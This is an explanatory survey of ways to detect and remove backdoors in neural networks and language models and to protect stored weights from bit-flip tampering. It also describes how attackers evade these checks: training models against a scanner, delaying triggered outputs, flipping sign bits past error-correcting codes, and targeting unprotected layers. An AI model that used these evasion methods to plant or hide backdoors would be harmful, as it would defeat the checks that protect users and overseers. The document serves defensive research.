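In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a backdoored network gives a real speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign the same label for different reasons. It detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the first image, but labels the second the same way because it detects a stop sign with a sticker. Their method records the last hidden layer's activations for all the examples with one label and compresses them to ten numbers per example. It then splits the examples into two groups with k-means,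 an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two group centres.

K-means produces two groups even if the class is clean, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. In most poisoned classes, the smaller group was about as large as the poisoned share. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious group and use it to classify the examples left out. If those examples were labeled as speed limits and the new network classifies most of them as stop signs, they are poison.

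On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. It does less well with subtle triggers: according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the activations of clean and poisoned images hardly separate when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. The method also fails on the "natural trojans" that networks learn from ordinary data. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images looked more suspicious than sets that contained triggered ones.

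Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each training example an outlier score instead. Let R(x_i) be the list of activations for example i, R̄ the average over all examples with the same label, and v the direction in which these lists vary most. The score is

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose a class has four clean images with activations (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and one poisoned image with activations (10, 0). The average is (2, 0). The activations vary most along the first coordinate, so v = (1, 0). Each clean image scores (0 − 2)² = 4, and the poisoned one scores (10 − 2)² = 64.

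The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned examples there could be, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest. Tran and colleagues prove that the score reliably separates poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. For a poisoned share of 5%, this guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart, and a smaller share requires a larger distance.

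On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor with a success rate of about 90%. Some of the triggers were single coloured pixels. After filtering and retraining, the rate at which the network misclassified triggered images was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The filter also discards clean data. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 from every class, so a clean class loses 7.5% of its 5,000 images.

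Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their own filter, because an attacker would have to make poisoned examples produce the same activations as the target class without controlling how the defender trains the network. A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) came close to this. Its poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger, and their activations hardly differed from those of clean images in the target class. The researchers tested spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and even specified which class to examine. In most cases, none of the 135 images the filter removed per class was poisoned.

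### The smallest patch that works on every image

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 scanner by Wang and colleagues, needs only the network and some clean images, not the training data. Making a network without a backdoor label every image "speed limit" takes a large change to each image, but if the network has a backdoor for that label, a patch no larger than the trigger is enough.

For each class t, the scanner searches for a mask m and a pattern δ that minimise

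ℓ(G(T(x)), t) + λ · Σ m

over the clean images, where T(x) is the image with the patch applied. The first term pushes every image into class t, and the second keeps the patch small. The scanner adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images. The result is one patch per class, and the sum of the mask values is its size.

Suppose a network has ten classes and the patch sizes are 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 102, 103, 105, 107 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from the median are 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 79.5, and their median is 3.0. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 4.45. The last class therefore scores 79.5 / 4.45, or about 17.9. The scanner flags a class if its patch is unusually small and its score is above 2, so it flags the last class but not the class with size 95, which scores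 about 1.0. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier would inflate it to about 24, reducing the outlier's score to about 3.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four with poisoned training data and two from the Purdue group. All six scored above 3, while their clean counterparts scored below 2. The scanner also flagged classes the attacker had not targeted, 23 in a backdoored network that recognises 1,283 people and one in a backdoored Purdue network. The full search of the 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, and dropping unpromising classes early cut this to 1.3 hours.

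The scanner relies on the trigger being small and working on images of every class. A colour tint over the whole picture needs a large mask, so the mask doesn't stand out as unusually small. If a trigger works only on stop signs, the smallest patch that moves every other image into the target class may be as large as in a clean network.

Attackers who know about the scanner have evaded it in other ways. Hong and colleagues lowered the success rate of a handcrafted backdoor, and HAMLOCK puts half of the backdoor in the chip. SoleFlip also evaded the scanner in the published examples, although it was not designed to.

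### Testing each input as it arrives

A defender can also look for triggers in the inputs without changing the network. STRIP (2019) blends each incoming image with several unrelated clean images and runs the network on every blend. The predictions for an ordinary stop sign are uncertain and vary between blends, but if the image contains a trigger, the network tends to predict the target class in every blend.

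STRIP measures the uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k

STRIP rejects an input if the average entropy of the network's predictions over its blends is unusually low. For a network with two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 1, while 99% and 1% give 0.08. The defender uses clean inputs to set the threshold, choosing how many of them to reject by mistake. Running the network on every blend makes each prediction slower.

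Reese and colleagues note in the TrojAI report that the method assumes the trigger overrides everything else in the image. An attacker can break this assumption with a trigger that works only on stop signs. Blending hides the stop sign, so the backdoor no longer fires on every blend and the entropy rises. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes such class-specific backdoors as harder to detect than those that work on any input.

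Screening has similar weaknesses in language models. Amgain and colleagues' hardware trojan defeated the screening method BEAT in most cases by delaying the harmful reply by 32 tokens. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that BEAT also failed on six models with backdoors in the embedding layer, the part that converts tokens into numbers. BEAT was designed for triggers that switch off a model's safety training, but these triggers changed a classification.

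A newer detector, UNMASK, screens prompts sent to diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) set the detector's threshold to reject 5% of clean prompts. On models without backdoors, UNMASK rejected 5.2% to 7.6% of clean prompts. At those rates, a service that receives a million clean prompts a day would reject more than 50,000 of them.

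### Pruning neurons and unlearning the trigger

Discarding a backdoored network is the safest response, but the user may have no replacement. Fine-pruning (2018) tries to save the network by removing neurons that seem unnecessary. The defender runs clean images through the network and deletes the least active neurons until accuracy falls to a chosen limit, then briefly retrains it on clean images to repair some of the damage. In the toy road-sign classifier, h3 is zero on every ordinary photograph, so pruning would delete it first and remove the backdoor without reducing accuracy.

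In practice, backdoors often share neurons with the main task, so pruning those neurons damages both. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly lowered the accuracy of their traffic-sign network. Handcrafting a backdoor helped it survive such pruning on one image dataset but not on another.

Unlearning starts from a trigger that a scanner has recovered. The defender adds it to clean images, keeps the correct labels and trains the network on them. In the toy classifier, let the weight v from h3 to the speed-limit score be 3.2. The network gives the stickered stop sign a probability of 0.55 for "speed limit". Training on this sign with the label "stop" and a step size of 1 changes v by

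Δv = (0 − 0.55) · 0.5 ≈ −0.27

After a second step, v is about 2.67, and the network classifies the sign correctly again. Training on ordinary photographs would not have changed v, because h3 is zero on them. This may be why a round of training on clean images failed to remove the backdoors planted by poisoned training that Wang and colleagues tested.

A defender who still has the poisoned training examples can use them, instead of a recovered trigger, to remove the backdoor. Chen and colleagues took a digit classifier trained on data that was one-third poisoned, corrected the labels of the examples that activation clustering had flagged, and continued training. The error rate fell from about 33% to less than 2%. This took 14 passes over the corrected examples, while training a new network took 80 passes over the whole dataset.

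Unlearning works only as well as the recovered trigger matches the real one. For the two Purdue networks, the recovered patches activated the backdoor's neurons about half as strongly as the original triggers did. A network could therefore learn to ignore the recovered patch and still respond to the original trigger.

### TrojAI's blind tests

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they made themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. The TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, had several teams compete on the same networks. The standards institute NIST kept the test networks secret and ran the teams' detectors on them. The competition began with image classifiers and later added text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models.

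The programme's main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't measure how many clean networks the detector will flag, which depends on the threshold the user sets.

The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis computes statistics of the weights, such as averages and extremes, and trains an ordinary classifier on them to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does. The table compares one team's weight analysis with the best reported trigger inversion in five rounds.

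| Round | Weight analysis, AUC | Trigger inversion, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis usually took less than an hour for all the networks in a round. It worked best on small networks and when the defender had clean networks for comparison. In a large network with a simple task, many weights hardly affect its output, and a backdoor can spread over them without leaving a clear sign.

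For language models, four teams reached an AUC of 1.00. One of them used BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also tends to complete that sentence when given its beginning, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. Across 125 models, including TrojAI's, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods.

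The perfect score applied to a narrow kind of backdoor, in which the triggers and outputs were random sentences. The organisers also kept only backdoors that succeeded more than 95% of the time. When they ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round and were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the networks. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

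For removal, the programme introduced a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A treatment's fidelity is the fraction by which it reduces the attack success rate (ASR), multiplied by the fraction of the model's original accuracy that remains. If ASR falls from 95% to 19% and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On image classifiers, simple weight pruning scored 0.52. The best method, which corrects the activations of suspicious inputs, scored at least 0.94, but it was trained on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with backdoors.

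Removal was much less successful in language models. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after treatment. Another entry lowered this rate to about 40% but reduced the model's score on a multiple-choice exam to 25%, the level of guessing. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) reports better results with a method that plants known triggers in the model, so that the unknown backdoor merges with them, and then trains the model to respond normally. It reports that triggers worked an average of 4.41% of the time after treatment and that clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5%.

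In their final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that backdoors can be detected in many settings but that removing them completely is still an unsolved problem. They call large language models a "security crisis" because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. This verdict is harsher than one would expect from the AUC of 1.00, but the tests behind that score did not include such triggers.

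### Recovering triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse can change a pixel gradually and follow the derivative, but a text changes in whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible triggers of three tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. Their scanner for Microsoft works in four steps:

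1. It gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often respond with examples of the poisoned data, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in these texts and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It places each candidate in front of a few harmless questions and computes a score.
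4. It tests the ten best candidates on further questions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor. First, with a real trigger, the question's tokens draw little on the trigger's tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Second, the model's output becomes more predictable. Third, its usual answer becomes unlikely.

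Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor, taken from the Sleeper Agents study, that makes a model repeat one hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. On three families of models, the scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83% of the backdoors, compared with 43%, 92% and 77% for BAIT.

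The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. One trigger looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Inexact triggers are common because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the five-token trigger worked about half the time. This helps the defender, who needs only some input that reveals the backdoor.

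Bullwinkel and colleagues write that they assume no knowledge of the attacker's goal. This is true of the search, but the last step needs a test for each kind of behaviour. They used a similarity score for the repeated sentence and a security checker for the code. The scanner covers only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, not those made by editing single neurons or flipping bits, and they tested it only on fixed triggers. They add that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

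The model also has to leak the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used ordinary sampling rather than the full scanner, but the results suggest that triggers based on meaning are harder to extract. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful behaviour and tried to work out which situation triggers it. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

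### Reading the trigger from the weights

Running a suspicious model can be risky if it controls tools. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovers triggers without running the model. The defender needs the base model and about five clean models that other people have fine-tuned from it. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspicious model's and measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

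This number is almost useless on its own. Token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions in any copy of a base model. Khilar therefore computes how many standard deviations each token lies above its average in the clean models. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

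Khilar then attacked the method. One attacker left the scanned layers out of the training and added random changes of a normal size to them. The method found none of these triggers, and all eight backdoors still worked every time. Another attacker added the detector's statistic to the training loss as a penalty, which also hid every trigger without lowering the attack success rate or clean accuracy.

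Even correctly detecting a backdoor may not show what to remove. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In models that switch to French or German after a trigger, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found some internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it.

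### How many clean models get flagged

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the defender sees only a model's replies and feeds each one back as the next prompt, hoping the conversation drifts into the trigger. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, a language model reads a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed the weights. The table compares these two methods with the ones above.

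| Study | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, repeated sentence | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 triggers | 0 of 6 models |
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | 40 of 47 models | 7 of 320 models |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* | 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds |

The false-positive rates of zero are weak evidence because so few clean models were tested. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13, and with only six clean models the true rate could be close to 40%. The loops' detection rates look low because the table counts single rounds of conversation. If the rounds were independent, 100 of them would have an 89% chance of finding a trigger and a 16% chance of raising a false alarm. These averages may not hold for any particular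 model, because the results differed between models.

The best estimate of the false-alarm rate, from the 320 clean models, is 2.2%. Even that is high for screening a public repository. If 100 out of 100,000 models had a backdoor, the detector would catch about 85 of them but also flag nearly 2,200 clean models, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. For a company that examines one model before using it, a false alarm only means having to examine that model more closely.

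As of late 2026, defenders can often find a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed output, especially if they have the original model for comparison. Their methods are much less reliable when the trigger is an idea, when the backdoor rarely activates, or when the attacker has trained the model to evade the detector.

### Changes made after the check

Most of this work, including TrojAI, aims to check a network before deployment. Such a check can't detect a later change in memory. In the toy classifier, a single bit flip creates the backdoor. Before the flip, the network is identical to the clean one, so even a perfect detector would pass it. After the flip, only the copy in memory has the backdoor, so scanning the file on disk again gives the same result.

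The defender could scan the copy in memory instead, but a scan that takes hours leaves the attacker time to flip a bit after it finishes. Screening the inputs avoids this problem because methods such as STRIP run the network with whatever weights are in memory at that moment. It can still miss the trigger for the reasons given above. An integrity check on the stored weights is more direct because it only has to detect whether any bits have changed.

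## Protecting stored weights from tampering

Once someone has approved a network's weights, a defender can try to keep them unchanged. This requires a trustworthy record to compare the weights with, such as a few extra bits stored next to each word of memory or a signed summary of the whole model file.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits along with the data. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits and uses only certain combinations of the 72 bits, called codewords. Any two codewords differ in at least four places, so the number of flipped bits determines what happens:

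- **One flip:** The word is still closest to the original codeword, and the memory controller restores it.
- **Two flips:** No codeword is closest, so the controller reports an error it cannot repair.
- **Three flips:** The word may now be one step from a wrong codeword. The controller then "repairs" it by flipping a fourth bit, and the program gets wrong data without a warning.
- **Four flips:** One codeword can turn into another, which the controller accepts.

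Engineers designed error-correcting codes for accidental errors, which seldom flip several bits in the same word. Rowhammer can flip several bits in one word. *BARE-AI* (2026), a study of hardware monitors for AI chips, lists clustered flips within one codeword among the patterns that can evade simple codes. GPUThor produced errors on an A6000 graphics card that the card's error correction could not repair.

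Error correction still makes a backdoor much harder to plant, because the memory would repair the single flip that OneFlip or SoleFlip needs. An attacker would need at least three weak cells in the same word to get past the correction, and the extra flips would also change neighbouring weights. Error correction slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by at most 10%.

### Refreshing the neighbours of a busy row

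Most DDR4 modules also have targeted row refresh, which detects rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes the rows next to them early, before their cells lose too much charge. It works only if it detects the hammering, and Roy and colleagues explain that an automated search can find access patterns it misses. Both ROBBIN and BridgeHammer flipped bits in modules with this protection.

CoarseHammer, which flips random bits in a model's few high-precision parameters, also got past it. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* describes a test on a real server, where the attacker had neither the weights nor the model file. For nine of ten models, the median accuracy after the attack was at most 0.3 percentage points above random guessing. Accuracy for the tenth, ResNet-50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for random guessing.

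### Hiding check bits in the weights

Many small devices have no error-correcting memory. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds error correction into the network's own weights. It measures which layers are most sensitive to bit flips and protects the highest bits of their weights. The check bits replace the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no extra memory. The stronger version of the code uses 88 check bits to protect 48 bits and can correct 12 errors per codeword. It can protect at most about 48% of the weights before the other layers run out of room for check bits.

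An attacker who flips the most sensitive bits often hits weights that lie close together, which can put more errors in one codeword than the error-correcting code can fix. When neighbouring weights shared codewords, 500 flips chosen by the Bit-Flip Attack left between 9 and 49 codewords beyond repair. Using a secret key to scatter the weights over the codewords reduced this number to zero in five of six settings. On CIFAR-10, the flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.1%, and correction raised it to 94.9%. An attacker who knew the code needed 23 times as many errors to do as much damage as on an unprotected network.

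These results rest on the generous assumption that errors hit the protected layers but not the layers that hold the check bits. A Rowhammer attacker could flip bits in both. In language models, Rahaman and colleagues also left the embedding and output matrices out of both the attacks and the protection. In theory, the protection needs little extra hardware. A circuit that detects flips as the weights load would add 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator.

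Attackers can also exploit a code meant to protect the weights. DeepNcode, a defence from 2024, stores each weight as a longer codeword and reads a damaged one as the nearest valid codeword. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes how an attacker who can observe the decoded weights can find the closest codeword that represents a weight of the opposite sign and flip enough bits to reach it. The decoder then treats the new weight as correct.

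### Training a network to tolerate flips

Flipping one bit can change an 8-bit weight from 0.25 to −6.15, as in the earlier example. If the layer's weights can only be 0.25 or −0.25, each weight takes one bit to store, and flipping that bit changes the weight by only 0.5.

He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, trained networks with such binary weights. They also tried piece-wise clustering, a less drastic method that keeps the usual weight format but penalises weights close to zero during training. The Bit-Flip Attack tends to target those weights because a single flip makes them very large. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, found that 84% of the attack's flips in one network hit weights stored as integers between −32 and 32.

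With these defences, the Bit-Flip Attack needed 19.3 times as many flips to ruin ResNet-20 and 480 times as many to ruin VGG-11. But the owner has to retrain the network and accept some loss of accuracy. In a test by Bai and colleagues, clustering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 91.01%. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that binary weights lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 11.2 percentage points, depending on the network and the images.

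Binary weights offer much less protection against attackers who want a particular answer. *T-BFA* (2020) describes an attack that makes a network assign inputs to a chosen class without a trigger. The attack needed about twice as many bit flips against clustering and five times as many against binary weights, but it still succeeded more than 97% of the time.

Binary weights can even make backdoor attacks easier. Wang and colleagues report that the Targeted Bit Trojan needed 206 flips on an ordinary network but only 50 on its binary version. With 50 flips allowed, binary weights raised the attack's success rate in five of eight combinations of network and dataset and lowered it in three. One likely reason is that the attack usually flips about four bits in each 8-bit weight it changes, while a binary weight has only one bit to flip.

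Other ways of making the weights less sensitive have also failed against some attacks. One defence multiplies every stored weight θ by a constant c and divides by c again before use, which shrinks the effect of small errors. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* points out that this does nothing against a flipped sign bit, because

−cθ / c = −θ

*BitHydra* (2025) presents an attack that makes language models write needlessly long answers. After the defender fine-tuned the models to shift their weights, the answers still averaged more than 1,775 tokens. Clipping the weights to each layer's original range did not stop the attack on Qwen1.5 or Llama 3 either.

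### Guarding only the most important weights

Protecting only a small part of the network takes fewer resources, if the defender can tell which part matters. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* tests this by shielding about 1% of the weights, mostly large ones in early layers, from a Bit-Flip Attack of up to ten flips. On ResNet-18, the average relative loss of accuracy fell from 89% to zero, and on ResNet-50 from 94% to 1.3%. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy, although the paper states that this protection nullified the attack on every model.

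If some weights are protected, attackers can target others. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies networks that control robots, repeats the attacker's search after each change in protection. Protecting the part that outputs the robot's movements did not help, because three flips in another layer were enough to break the model. Protecting a different set of weights let the model withstand 100 flips. On another model, protecting 14% of the component that generates movements failed because the search found useful bits elsewhere.

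### A checksum for every group of weights

A defender can also detect flips while the network runs and then repair the damage. In RADAR, the processor adds up a group of 8-bit weights each time it loads them from memory. From the sum M, it calculates a signature of two bits:

A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2  
B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down. The processor compares the signature with one computed from the original weights and kept in secure memory on the chip. Flipping a top bit changes M by 128, so it always changes B.

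Take a group of four weights stored as 5, −3, 20 and 10:

| Bits flipped | Weights afterwards | M | A, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −3, 20, 10 | 32 | 0, 0 | |
| Top bit of 5 | −123, −3, 20, 10 | −96 | 1, 1 | Caught |
| Top bits of 5 and 20 | −123, −3, −108, 10 | −224 | 1, 0 | Caught |
| Top bits of 5 and −3 | −123, 125, 20, 10 | 32 | 0, 0 | Missed |
| b₆ of 5 | 69, −3, 20, 10 | 96 | 0, 0 | Missed |

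In the fourth row, one flip lowers the sum by 128 and the other raises it by 128, so they cancel out. To make this harder to exploit, Li and colleagues use a secret key that reverses the sign of some weights before adding them. If the key reverses only the −3, the same two flips change the sum from 38 to −218 and the signature becomes 1, 0, so the check catches them. If the key reverses both weights or neither, the flips still cancel out and the check misses them. RADAR therefore also groups weights that lie far apart in the layer, at a secret distance, so that the attacker doesn't know which weights share a group.

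When a signature doesn't match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero. This works fairly well because most weights are already small. On ResNet-18 with photographs in 1,000 classes, RADAR caught 9.6 of 10 flips on average. The flips had cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and zeroing the affected groups restored it to 61% to 66%, depending on group size. (The abstract's figure of more than 69% does not match these detailed results.) In a simulation, the check increased computation time by 1.8% for this network and 5.3% for the smaller ResNet-20. The signatures for ResNet-18 took up 5.6 KB. A standard error-detecting code would have added about 10% to the time.

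Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method but not the secrets and adds ten bit flips meant to cancel the original ten. Detection stayed about as high as before with the scattered groups but dropped sharply without them.

The last row of the table shows a more serious gap for backdoors. Flipping b₆ changes M by only 64, which alters the signature about half the time. Li and colleagues argue that this matters little because an attacker needs about 30 such flips, instead of 10, to ruin ResNet-20. But the toy backdoor needs only one flip of b₆, and SoleFlip later showed that one flip can be enough in real quantised networks. RADAR's optional third signature bit, ⌊M / 64⌋ mod 2, closes this gap for single flips because a change of 64 in M always alters that bit.

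The check also has to cover more than the 8-bit weights. CoarseHammer flips bits in biases and other high-precision parameters, which RADAR's signatures don't cover. These parameters make up so little of a model that storing a second copy of them would take almost no extra memory.

### Decoy neurons and random exits

*NeuroPots* (2023) reduces the overhead of detection by luring attackers to decoy weights. The defender adjusts a few neurons so that their weights look especially useful to an attacker who ranks bits by their derivatives. A checksum then has to cover only these weights. The approach depends on attackers choosing bits this way, and one who doesn't calculate derivatives has no particular reason to hit a decoy.

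Aegis tries to limit the effect of bit flips rather than detect them. The defender leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a small classifier to each of several hidden layers, so that an image can be classified before it reaches the final layer. For each image, the system picks a few of these classifiers at random, typically three, and uses the first whose confidence is above a threshold such as 95%. If none reaches the threshold, it uses the last of those it picked. A flip in the final layer has no effect on an image classified earlier. The defender also trains the added classifiers on the outputs of a deliberately damaged copy of the network, to make them less sensitive to flips in the layers before them.

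Wang and colleagues allowed each attack 50 flips and tested two networks on four datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates:

| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan | 64% to 100% | 10% to 36% | 27% to 58% |
| ProFlip | 77% to 99% | 16% to 34% | 26% to 44% |
| Bai and colleagues' attack on one image | 52% to 100% | 0.3% to 20% | 10% to 61% |

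An attacker who knows about Aegis and targets all the exits at once therefore still succeeds fairly often. The exit also changes between queries, so an attacker who can submit the same triggered image repeatedly gets several chances. In one protected network, ordinary ProFlip succeeded on 58% of images with 500 bit flips.

Aegis lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. It roughly halved the computing time because its added classifiers labeled many images before they reached the final layer. These classifiers enlarged a small ResNet-32 from 1.9 MB to 6.1 MB and a VGG-16 from 58.3 MB to 65.6 MB.

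Aegis did less well in later tests. *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a student project at the University of Toronto, tested it on handwritten digits. These are so easy to recognise that many images left through the early exits, which makes it easier to predict which exit an image will take. Training the added classifiers on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images protected all four networks against ProFlip better than training them on a damaged copy of the network did.

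CoarseHammer, which aims to ruin a network rather than plant a backdoor, defeated Aegis. ResNet-18's accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing in every run, after a median of six bit flips instead of four. Choosing among the exits at random doesn't help because the parameters CoarseHammer corrupts affect nearly all of them.

### Hashes and signatures for model files

An attacker who edits a model file can change as many weights as they like, so a defence that only makes each bit flip less harmful is of little use. A cryptographic hash reduces a file of any size to a short number, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. RADAR's two-bit signature, by contrast, has only four possible values, which means that many different groups of weights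 share the same signature.

A hash helps only if the user gets it from a source the attacker does not control. Someone who can replace a model in a repository can often replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature of the hash solves this problem, because only the publisher can produce it. A large model usually consists of many files, so the publisher can list the hash of each file and sign the list. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models this way.

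The user still has to check whose signature it is, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key and the signature will be valid. Quantising or fine-tuning a model produces new files that the original signature does not cover, so whoever makes the new version has to sign it.

A hash or signature also protects any backdoor that was in the weights from the start. Checksums and error-correcting codes have the same limit, because the defender calculates them from weights that may already contain a backdoor. RADAR would treat a bit flip as an attack even if it happened to disable the backdoor.

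Checking the file also misses later changes in memory, such as those made by Wang and colleagues' BridgeHammer attack. Hashing the copy in memory at intervals would detect these changes only at the next check, while RADAR checks the weights each time the processor loads them.

### Running the model in protected memory

Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents other programs and the operating system cannot read. The processor can send a customer a signed statement identifying the program loaded there, which is called remote attestation. If that program checks the hash of the weights before using them, the customer can confirm that a cloud service is running the approved model.

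These environments often encrypt their memory, which makes it much harder to plant a backdoor with Rowhammer. Under a common method, the processor encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and one flipped bit scrambles the whole block on decryption. In a network with 8-bit weights, 16 neighbouring weights would take on unpredictable values, so the attacker could still damage the network but could not choose the new weights. Some environments also store a check code for each block and stop the program if the data doesn't match it, so an attacker can interrupt the service but not quietly alter its answers.

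The protection has to cover every memory that holds the weights, including the memory on a graphics card. It also depends on the processor that enforces it, because a malicious circuit in that processor could change the weights after decryption.
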